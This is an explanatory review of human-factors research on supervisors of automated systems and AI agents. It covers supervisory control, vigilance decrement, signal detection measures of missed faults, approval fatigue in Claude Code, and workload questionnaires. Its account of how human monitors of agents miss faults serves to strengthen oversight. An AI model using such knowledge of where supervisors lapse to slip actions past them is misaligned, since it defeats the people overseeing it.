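# Measuring the attention and workload of people who supervise autonomous AI systems

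## The supervisor's task and how its failures are counted

Many people now watch machines for a living. An airline pilot watches an autopilot, a control-room operator watches a chemical plant, and a programmer watches an AI agent, which is software that turns a goal stated in plain language into a plan and carries it out by running commands, editing files or using websites. A supervisor here is anyone who watches, approves or reviews an automated system's work and can stop or correct it. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, began studying supervisors in the mid-twentieth century, largely because they sometimes fail to notice that the machine has gone wrong. Researchers measure supervisors' attention and workload to try to predict when such failures are likely.

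### From operating to supervising

Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control because it resembles managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition and a broad one. Under the strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop itself by sensing, acting, sensing the result and acting again without waiting for anyone. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and tries another fix meets this definition. The broad definition requires only that a computer stand between the person and the process, condensing data into a display or expanding a command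 into detailed actions.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat quickly, while lessons feed back into planning only at long intervals. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, which is useful because a supervisor can notice that something is odd and still misread what it is. Supervising rather than operating also changes what an observer can record. Someone steering a vehicle by hand produces a continuous trace of movements, whereas a supervisor acts in bursts and most of the work between bursts is thinking.

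The classic account of what goes wrong is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people two jobs: checking that the automatic system is working, and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it isn't.

Taking over requires skills that the automation has left unused. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long spell of watching may overshoot and set the process swinging. The operator then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the handling was clumsy. A supervisor who takes over also lacks current knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act the moment an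 alarm sounds has no time to do this, and the alarm means that the process probably needs unusual treatment.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless, although it looks like the easier job. She cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened (later called the vigilance decrement). She also argued that even an alert person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer is there to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how they are supposed to do that if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions in the first place.

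Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks in a five-page paper that offers arguments but few measurements. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents and claim that long use of agents wears down the critical judgement needed to oversee them. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents is early or self-reported. It also points out that, unlike the plant operator, the person overseeing an agent is usually also its customer, who wants the job finished and has to interrupt it to check it.

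*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating human variability as a liability to eliminate or control, since few of the field's own remedies would work without it. A record of failures alone is therefore not enough to judge a supervisor, because it leaves out the faults that the same adaptable person caught.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Different forms of supervising AI agents leave very different records. In one form, approval before the fact, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person's answer. Claude Code, the coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default, asking before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. On 14 August 2026, the company changed the default on several plans, so that an automatic check now vets most actions in the person's place. Approval gives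 researchers the fullest record of what supervisors do. The log can record the request, the answer and the seconds between them, and because every request gets an answer, every faulty action is either refused or approved. But the log doesn't show whether the person read the request. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people keep clicking but stop paying close attention to what they approve.

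In the monitoring form, the system runs without asking for approval, and the supervisor watches and can step in. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) class approval prompts as part of real-time monitoring, which makes sense for designers because both happen while the agent is working. EDPS (2025), the data-protection authority for the institutions of the European Union, regards this period as the critical window, in which a person can still act before an output takes effect. But approval and monitoring need to be measured separately. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users tend to stop approving each step and let the agent run, yet interrupt it more often during complex tasks. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update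 from Anthropic)*, the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

A log of such a run records nothing about the supervisor except interruptions, unless someone has added other instruments. Forty-five minutes without an interruption can mean that the supervisor was attentive and the agent made no mistakes, that the supervisor overlooked a mistake, or that the supervisor was away.

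The remaining form is review of finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a company whose research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests (proposed code changes) for people to review by morning. A review log can show when the reviewer opened the work, what comments and corrections followed, and whether the reviewer accepted it. Its times are harder to interpret than those of an approval prompt, since a document can stay open when nobody is at the screen.

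Reviewers also choose how much to examine, and that choice limits which faults they can find. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the true average, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the output passed. The team found the fault only when they went back over the agent's procedure.

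But reviewing the procedure takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The answer was two city names, and reading the messages to check it would take half an hour at 240 words a minute.

### Hits, false alarms and the two ways to miss more

In each of these forms, an action either contains a fault or is harmless, and the supervisor either flags it or lets it pass. Flagging a fault is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging a harmless action is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faults that the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the supervisor flags.

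Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, explains why both rates are necessary. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems in general as a signal detection task. In the theory, every event gives the supervisor some evidence that something is wrong. The amount of evidence from harmless events follows a bell curve. Faults give more evidence on average, so their curve is centered higher. The curves overlap, and the supervisor has to choose how much evidence is enough to flag an event.

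Two quantities then describe the supervisor. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures in standard deviations, on the assumption that both curves have the same width. At a d' of zero the person cannot tell faults from harmless events at all. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence that the person demands before flagging. Both follow from the observed rates:

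d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28.

Suppose a supervisor begins a shift by catching 80% of faults and flagging 10% of harmless actions. Some hours later the hit rate has dropped to 60%, so twice as many faults get through. The drop does not necessarily mean that the supervisor has become worse at spotting faults.

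| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of shift | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if false alarms have fallen | 60% | 3% | 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Later, if false alarms have not changed | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 | 0.51 |

If false alarms have fallen to 3%, d' is still about 2.1. The supervisor distinguishes faults from harmless actions as well as before but has become more reluctant to flag anything. If false alarms are still at 10%, d' has dropped to about 1.5, and the supervisor distinguishes the two less well. (In that case c also rises, although the flagging point has not moved relative to harmless events, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which shifts when the curves move closer together.) An instruction to flag more readily could recover hits in either case, but it would also add false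 alarms, and in the second case it would not restore the lost discrimination.

A supervisor who rarely flags actions isn't necessarily negligent. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how the best criterion depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of error is. If one action in a hundred is faulty and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best policy is to flag only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a fault as from a harmless action. The threshold falls to equally likely only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who learns on the job that the system is almost always right, and who loses time with every interruption, therefore has reason to let more through, though the organisation may weigh a miss quite differently.

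Overall accuracy does not show any of this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two imaginary forensic analysts whose AI tools lead them to identical outcomes by different strategies. It recommends signal detection measures because they can show whether a tool's design has changed how much evidence its user requires. Sensitivity is also ambiguous, because it reflects both the person and the display. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, the person must detect them, and the person must interpret them correctly. In the fruit-fly case, someone who reviewed only the final numbers would have missed the fault however alert they were.

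Figures from real products rarely include enough to work out both quantities. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect supervisor would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results should be treated with some caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was making the case for the automatic check that replaced human approval, but the hit rate is still very low.

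The article does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the decline from 17% to 5% has two possible explanations. If refusals of harmless commands fell over the same period from, say, 3% to 0.5%, then d' stayed at about 0.9 and the testers had only become more willing to click yes. If those refusals held steady, the testers had become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. For the monitoring form, the false-alarm rate is hard even to define, because the work of an agent that runs without pausing does not divide into countable harmless events. The analyst has to cut the session into steps or minutes, and the rate depends on how this is done.

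### What an organisation can record instead

Counting misses is the most direct way to find out whether supervision works, but in ordinary operation it is far too slow. A supervisor who handles 200 actions a day, of which one in a thousand is faulty, encounters a fault about once every five working days. An analyst comparing two periods would need roughly 80 faults from each, or about 400 working days per period, to distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 60% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. This assumes that someone eventually discovers every miss. Until a miss is discovered, it appears in the log as an ordinary approval and makes the supervisor's record look better than it should.

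The causes of a miss are no easier to observe. Nobody can see directly how much of a person's limited mental capacity the work is taking up, or whether someone looking at the screen is attending to it. An organisation that wants to know promptly whether its supervisors are still catching faults must therefore record a proxy, something observable that stands in for a mental state. Response times, hours on duty and eye movements are all candidates, and each is worth recording only so far as it helps to predict missed faults. A plausible proxy can easily fail. A classic way to make plant operators attend to a steady process was to have them keep a written log of its readings. But a full log doesn't show that they were paying attention because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

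## Vigilance: why detection falls during a watch

The half-hour limit on visual attention that Bainbridge cited goes back to the Second World War. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). He studied the operators' working conditions, reproduced their monotony in a laboratory task, and published the results in 1948. Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at such tasks over time.

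### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one equal step per second, and had to report its occasional double steps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 double steps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour, so about one movement in 100 to 150 was a double step. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

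Accuracy had fallen by about 10% after 30 minutes and declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Other laboratories found the same decline at different levels of detection. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reproduces three curves from observers who received about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% on one curve and from around 70% to just over 50% on the other two.

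Shalev reports that a half-hour break restored performance completely. In one version of the experiment, people watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for a telephone message. Having to wait made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Mackworth also gave one group a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and told them to expect more signals then. Knowing beforehand when to concentrate did not improve their performance.

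People also slow down. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a mock-up of a highly automated air-traffic display for two hours, with 10 signals every half hour, and took longer to detect them as the session went on. Slowing and missing seem to go together. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which Jenkins had people press a button at occasional flashes of light while they watched a Mackworth clock. On average, they were best at catching double steps and avoiding false reports when they were answering the flashes quickly. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the slowing and the misses.

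### Seeing less or flagging less

A falling hit rate can mean that observers have become less sensitive to signals or that they have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers had become more reluctant to report signals. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch for brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand, and found that d', the measure of sensitivity, had fallen. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory used a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds, with occasional flashes slightly brighter, and again found no fall in d'.

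*The vigilance decrement* traces part of the disagreement to the pace of the work. In this research, an event is anything the observer has to judge, and a signal is an event that needs reporting. Jane Mackworth found in 1965 that observers' sensitivity to brighter flashes, the signals, declined when ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

Having to rely on memory can also make detection worse during a watch. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people listen for 45 minutes to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone in a burst of noise, which required no memory of earlier sounds. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than the standard they remembered. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which is consistent with people demanding more evidence before responding. But sensitivity (d') fell only in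 the group that had to compare tones with a remembered standard at the fast rate. A supervisor who checks an agent's rapid actions against an instruction given an hour earlier is in a similar position, and showing the instruction next to each action should help.

In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the great majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.73. They concluded that the loss was much more common than earlier reviewers had believed. A faster pace made the loss much worse when people compared a physical feature such as brightness with one they remembered, but slightly reduced it when everything they had to compare was in front of them.

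Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity when false alarms are already close to zero. Suppose an observer catches 95% of signals and raises one false alarm in 100 harmless events, which gives a d' of about 4.0. Later the observer demands more evidence and catches 80%. If sensitivity has not changed, the false-alarm rate should now be about one in 1,100. An analyst with 100 harmless events will probably see no false alarms, and must substitute another value because z of zero is infinite. Half a false alarm is a common choice, and it gives a d' of 3.4, which looks like a drop in sensitivity even though the observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

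To test this, Thomson's team asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional words for other creatures, which produced a fair number of false alarms. Across all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall during the session. When the team analysed only the words for four-legged animals and other creatures, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument and the method, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson's paper passes over much of the older evidence. The floor problem affects short, easy tasks, but it can't explain the results of experiments such as Jane Mackworth and Taylor's, where most conditions produced plenty of false alarms.

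The observer may also not be attending at all, as Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963, and neither d' nor c captures this. Suppose the supervisor from the earlier example, who starts a shift catching 80% of faults and flagging 10% of harmless actions, later spends a quarter of the time thinking about something else. The hit rate drops to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 7.5%. By the usual formulas, d' falls from 2.1 to 1.7 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.59, so the supervisor seems both less discerning and more cautious, even though they judge the actions they look at just as they did before.

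Recent studies have tried to separate such lapses from the other two causes by measuring how detection rises with the strength of the signal. Someone with poor sensitivity misses mostly weak signals, while someone whose attention lapses misses strong ones too. Using this method in 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to a large dataset that had earlier shown a clear loss of sensitivity, they found an increase in lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that the later studies with this method support only the stricter criterion and the lapses. If they are right, supervisors could have recognised many of the faults they miss late in a watch.

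### Rare faults and faint ones

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was a little larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained such a target, depending on the condition. In conditions with rarer targets, observers caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Over the session, d' held steady while the criterion became somewhat stricter, especially when targets were rare.

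Craig proposed in the 1970s that people match how often they report signals to how often signals seem to occur. They expect too many at first and report fewer as they learn. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. On this account, part of the decrement is a reasonable adjustment. But when faults are very rare, a supervisor who matches their rate can miss most of them. If one action in a thousand is faulty, a supervisor with a d' of 2.1 who flags one action in a thousand will catch only about 15% of the faults. Most of the flags will land on harmless actions because these vastly outnumber the faulty ones.

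Detection also depends on how clear the signal is. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies of simple signals and found that detection during a watch depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal to begin with. Nuechterlein and colleagues (1983) had people look for a zero in a stream of blurred digits, and the blurring made their sensitivity fall rapidly. Broadbent (1971) reviewed the field and concluded that there was no decrement for signals that stayed in view until somebody noticed them. This is a reason to prefer approval prompts to a log that scrolls past, provided the supervisor reads the prompts.

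Telling people during a task how many signals they have caught and how often they have raised a false alarm also reduces the decrement. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019) report in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* that the benefit can last into a later session without feedback. Ordinary supervision provides very little feedback, since a supervisor who has missed a fault usually hears nothing about it.

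### Four explanations

Theories of the decrement differ most clearly in what they expect to bring detection back.

| Explanation | Why detection falls | What should make the fall steeper | What should restore detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling arousal | The person becomes drowsy or sluggish | Dull surroundings, lack of sleep | Stimulation, caffeine |
| Depleted resources | Sustained concentration uses up a limited mental supply | Harder judgements, faster events | Rest or easier work |
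| Mindlessness | Monotony lets the person respond automatically | Repetitive work with too little to do | Variety |
| Motivation | Other goals come to seem more worthwhile | Low stakes, tempting alternatives | A reason to care, even without rest |

Arousal plays some part, since caffeine and the stimulant modafinil substantially reduce the decrement without removing it (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026, *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*). But drowsiness does not explain why people often find watching so tiring. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that vigilance is hard and stressful mental work, and that performance falls because the effort depletes the resources that attention needs.

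The resource theory fits many of the results on task difficulty. Comparing a fast stream of events with memory seems to be the most demanding kind of watching, and it produces some of the largest losses of sensitivity. The mindlessness theory has trouble explaining this, because it attributes the decrement to attention drifting when a task demands too little. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, also say that the mindlessness theory struggles to explain decrements in complex and engaging tasks. They add that the resource theory does not readily explain why the decrement can set in so fast or why brief breaks and changes of task can undo it. Mackworth's telephone message is also hard to explain by a loss of resources, because it improved detection without giving anyone a rest.

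The motivational account explains the effect of the telephone message well. It assumes that the brain keeps comparing the value of the present task with that of other things the person could be doing, and that attention wanders when an alternative seems more worthwhile. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, describe a possible mechanism in the locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brainstem that supplies nearly all of the cortex's norepinephrine, a chemical that regulates alertness. Two areas at the front of the brain send it estimates of the task's costs and benefits. While the benefits exceed the costs, it fires at a moderate background rate, and things that matter to the task stand out. As the task continues, concentrating takes more effort and the rewards become less appealing. The background rate then rises, relevant things stand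 out less from irrelevant ones, and the person begins to think about something else.

If this is right, a reward should improve detection without a rest. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment by Massar and colleagues in which people paid for good performance did better at a vigilance task and stayed engaged for longer. In a driving simulator, a system that turned good driving into a game delayed fatigue and reduced accidents. But Sharpe, Horne and Blacker say that motivation has a real but modest effect, and they doubt that it can reliably override the limits on attention.

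These theories are easier to separate in principle than by experiment. A telephone call, for example, is at once a stimulus, a change and a reason to try harder. Thomson and colleagues also proposed a compromise in which the total supply of attention stays the same, but the person gradually loses the control needed to keep it on the task, so more of it goes to daydreaming. *The vigilance decrement* endorses Broadbent's view that no single theory will cover every case. That view is probably correct, but it leaves an employer unsure whether a supervisor whose detection is falling needs a rest, a more varied job or a better reason to look.

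### The evidence from blood flow

Supporters of the resource theory looked for signs of depletion in the brain's blood supply. One of their methods was transcranial Doppler sonography, which Mehta and Parasuraman explain in *Neuroergonomics* (2013). An emitter on the head sends ultrasound towards the middle cerebral artery, where moving red blood cells reflect it at a slightly different frequency. The size of the change shows how fast the blood is flowing, and blood flows faster when the neurons that the artery serves are working harder. Imaging studies, some using this technique, found that activity at the front of the brain declined along with detection. Warm and his colleagues took the decline in activity as a sign that resources were running down.

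Chong and Baldwin doubt that blood flow can show this, because it reflects how much oxygen the brain receives, and the amount the brain uses changes much less. A demanding task does not significantly change total blood flow to the brain, and local changes are 5% or less. The brain also uses nearly the same total energy whether a person is working or resting, so it is hard to say what has run out. Chong and Baldwin suggest that the effect of a long watch might instead be a build-up of strengthened connections between neurons, which sleep later scales back, but this idea is no easier to test in a control room.

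Mehta and Parasuraman add that heart rate and blood pressure affect the velocity of blood in the artery, and that brain measurements of this kind are correlational. A more basic problem is that several theories predict the same reading. A person who has run out of resources and a person who has plenty left but whose mind has wandered should both show less activity in the areas that the task uses. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher would have to offer the observer a reward late in the watch, without a rest, and see whether blood flow and detection both recover.

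### From the laboratory to real supervision

Supervising a machine usually involves more than watching a pointer. A study published in 2019 by researchers at the University of Central Florida, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and other institutions came closer to this kind of work by putting 131 students in charge of four simulated drones for two hours. In one of the two most important tasks, students counted green diamonds among other shapes on an image. In the other, they checked whether the automation had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, where friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in size and gun length. In both tasks the automation proposed an answer and the student confirmed or changed it within 20 or 30 seconds, much as the supervisor of an AI agent answers an approval prompt. The automation was right 86.7% of the time for about half of the students and 60%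 of the time for the rest.

Accuracy at counting diamonds held up fairly well. It dipped during the first hour. In the second hour, it was back at its starting level with the more reliable automation and only slightly lower at times with the less reliable automation. Accuracy at checking tanks held up less well. With the less reliable automation, it was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell for an hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest point, the drop had an effect size of 1.99, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. With the more reliable automation, the drop was smaller and lasted about half an hour.

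The decline began later than in typical laboratory tasks, where most of it comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. The results partly support each theory. Performance fell more on the harder task, especially when poor automation left the student more to do, as depletion predicts. Yet the students rated their workload at only 32 to 40 out of 100, and their performance recovered without a break, when they could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes. The researchers attributed the recovery to a final burst of motivation, which they suggested made up for slowly depleted resources.

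They had also expected tired students to rely more on the automation. On the tank task, the students instead agreed with it less and less, until they relied on it less than its accuracy warranted. Checking the recommendation may have come to feel like an extra chore. The study is a limited guide to professional work because the participants were students and each 15 minutes contained only seven to nine of each task. It also counted all kinds of correct decisions together, so it can't show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed.

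Other drone simulations suggest that people sustain detection better when they have something to do. In one, people detected fewer threat warnings over a session of about 32 minutes. In a follow-up, where they could destroy a target with the mouse after spotting it, the decline disappeared.

Sceptics doubt that the laboratory findings apply fully to real work. They point out that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from the screen. Some researchers blame the decrement on dull laboratory displays that leave people with no sense of control. In experiments on flying and airport screening, trained people have shown a much smaller decrement than novices, and in some cases none. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge the argument that experienced operators can compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and procedures.

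But Sharpe and colleagues think the underlying limit is real, citing a review of occupational studies in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air-traffic and lifeguarding tasks. Lifeguards began to get worse after as little as five minutes of continuous watching. Experience affected the size of the decline but did not prevent it. Sharpe and colleagues also report that partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, often exceeded 0.70 in that review, and infer that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. That inference is too strong, because when researchers test the same people repeatedly, the measure normally leaves out the stable differences between them. A high value therefore shows that the decline was consistent, but is of little use for predicting how many faults a given supervisor will miss.

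The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Experts do better when they know what a fault looks like and where it is likely to appear, and when they have something to do between faults. A lifeguard at a crowded pool has little to do except watch for a brief, rare event. Overseeing an AI system can resemble either job, depending on how the organisation sets it up. Sharpe and colleagues expect it to become more like the lifeguard's, because the AI takes over the active searching and leaves the person to watch for its exceptions. They think researchers still need to find out how quickly people disengage from an automated system that rarely fails.

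## Cognitive load: too much work and too little

The students who supervised simulated drones got much worse at checking tanks even though they rated their workload as low. Supervisors also miss faults for the more familiar reason that they have too much to check. To prevent either failure, an organisation needs a way to tell how heavy its supervisors' workload is.

### Demand relative to capacity

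Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, review 68 definitions of cognitive load, or mental workload, and conclude that none is generally accepted. Many compare what the work demands with what the person can supply. *Dual Frequency Head Maps* quotes one such definition, in which workload is the portion of a person's processing capacity that "is actually required to meet system demands".

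If load is a fraction, it can rise in two ways. Suppose that vetting an agent's commands takes up 60% of a rested supervisor's capacity. If commands start arriving half as fast again, the load goes up to 90%. It also goes up to 90% if the commands stay the same but the supervisor slept badly and has a third less capacity. (The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has a unit for mental capacity.)

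Load is easy to confuse with effort, fatigue and stress. Effort is what a person puts in, so someone who approves commands without checking them is making little effort at a demanding job. Fatigue builds up over hours and lingers after the work stops, while load can go from low to excessive in seconds. People use "stress" for both a cause and an effect. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains how the international standard ISO 10075-1 separates the two. Mental stress is everything outside a person that affects them mentally, such as the task, the equipment and the workplace, and mental strain is the immediate effect on that person. By these definitions, two supervisors with the same job and workplace are under equal stress but may be under very different strain.

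Cognitive load theory is a theory of instruction. It divides a learner's load into three parts: the difficulty of the material (intrinsic load), the way the material is presented (extraneous load), and the work of turning it into lasting knowledge (germane load). A supervisor is usually trying to catch faults rather than learn, but the idea of extraneous load still applies, because a badly laid-out log makes the same fault harder to find.

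### Why some jobs interfere more than others

Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, is one of the main limits on capacity. Psychologists often put its limit at about four unrelated items. A programmer who reviews an agent's change to a payment system might have to keep in mind the original request, the function on the screen, another file that uses it, and the error that prompted the change. If a second agent asks a question at that moment, the programmer is likely to lose track of something. Experience helps because long-term memory has no such limit, so someone who knows the software well can treat several of those items as one familiar pattern.

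How much two tasks interfere also depends on their type. In Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several partly separate supplies of attention, and tasks compete most when they draw on the same ones. The theory separates perceiving and thinking from responding, seeing from hearing, and spatial from verbal material. It also separates focal vision, which people use to read, from ambient vision, which gives a general sense of the surroundings.

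By this theory, reading one agent's log interferes with reading another's, because both tasks are visual and verbal and both require thought. A spoken alert would not compete with the log for visual attention, but it would still compete for verbal attention. A plain tone should interfere less, though the supervisor must still stop reading to find out what caused it.

### Asking people how loaded they are

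Researchers most often measure load by asking people to rate it, usually with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) drew on 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. Use of the questionnaire is still growing. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

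The questionnaire has two parts, which *An examination of the interrelationships among NASA-TLX dimensions utilizing the DEMATEL method* sets out. The person first rates the task from 0 to 100 on six scales. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from zero to five, is its weight. The overall score is

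score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

In the simulated-flight study *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, participants needed only about 30 seconds to complete both parts after each 20 minutes of flying.

The table gives made-up answers from two supervisors. One handles a rapid stream of approval requests, and the other watches a system that almost never does anything wrong.

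| Scale | What the person rates | Busy approver: rating | Busy approver: weight | Idle monitor: rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, searching | 80 | 5 | 45 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 20 |
| Performance | How badly the task went | 40 | 1 | 65 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 65 | 3 | 85 |
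| Frustration | Irritation, insecurity, discontent | 55 | 2 | 90 |

The approver's weighted score is 1,025 ÷ 15, or about 68. Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 52.5. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the questionnaire, 29 of which compared the two methods. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Hart concluded that "you can take your pick".

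The idle monitor and the approver have the same plain average, 52.5, although the approver needs fewer requests and the monitor needs more to do. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a warning that a single total can hide the separate causes of workload. Hart regards the separate scales as one of the questionnaire's main strengths. An organisation that gives supervisors the questionnaire should keep all six ratings.

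Self-report still misses a good deal. Hart and Staveland point out that each moment's experience soon gives way to the next, so a later rating can draw only on what the person remembers. A supervisor who was overwhelmed for three minutes when a fault came through may rate the whole shift as easy. People also mean different things by workload, so one person's rating may reflect time pressure and another's effort, and there is no true value to check either against.

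People agree fairly well about which tasks are harder, even when their scores differ. The questionnaire is therefore better suited to comparing how the same supervisors rate two ways of organising their work than to deciding which supervisor is overloaded. Hart doubted that anyone was close to finding a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high across different tasks. Supervisors who know that their employer reads the scores also have a reason to adjust them.

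### What happens when there is too much to do

Rising load does not cause errors right away, because people can compensate by trying harder. Longo and colleagues describe a theory that anxiety harms efficiency (performance divided by effort) more than performance itself. A supervisor might catch as many faults at four in the afternoon as at ten in the morning but find it much harder, and the hit rate would not show the difference.

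Researchers sometimes add a small second task, such as responding to an occasional tone, to see how much spare capacity a person has. This can reveal strain before performance on the main task drops. Longo and colleagues caution that the second task may disrupt the main one, and that it detects only large changes in load.

When extra effort is no longer enough, attention tends to narrow to whatever seems most urgent. Hart and Staveland add that people who feel overloaded may drop tasks, respond quickly or accept a lower standard of performance. Checks are easy for a supervisor to drop. An agent that needs an answer stops working until it gets one, but skipping a log saves time immediately and, on most days, causes no trouble because the log contains no fault.

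People who feel overloaded may behave in this way even when the demands on them are objectively low. This is a good reason to ask supervisors about their workload, despite the weaknesses of ratings. A manager might think the number of requests per hour is reasonable when the person answering them has already begun to skim.

### What happens when there is too little

Someone with little to do is likely to start thinking about something else. Longo and colleagues also describe malleable attentional resource theory, which holds that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. If the theory is right, a supervisor who has been idle for an hour has less capacity when an alarm sounds than one who has been moderately busy. The idle supervisor could then go from underload to overload almost at once.

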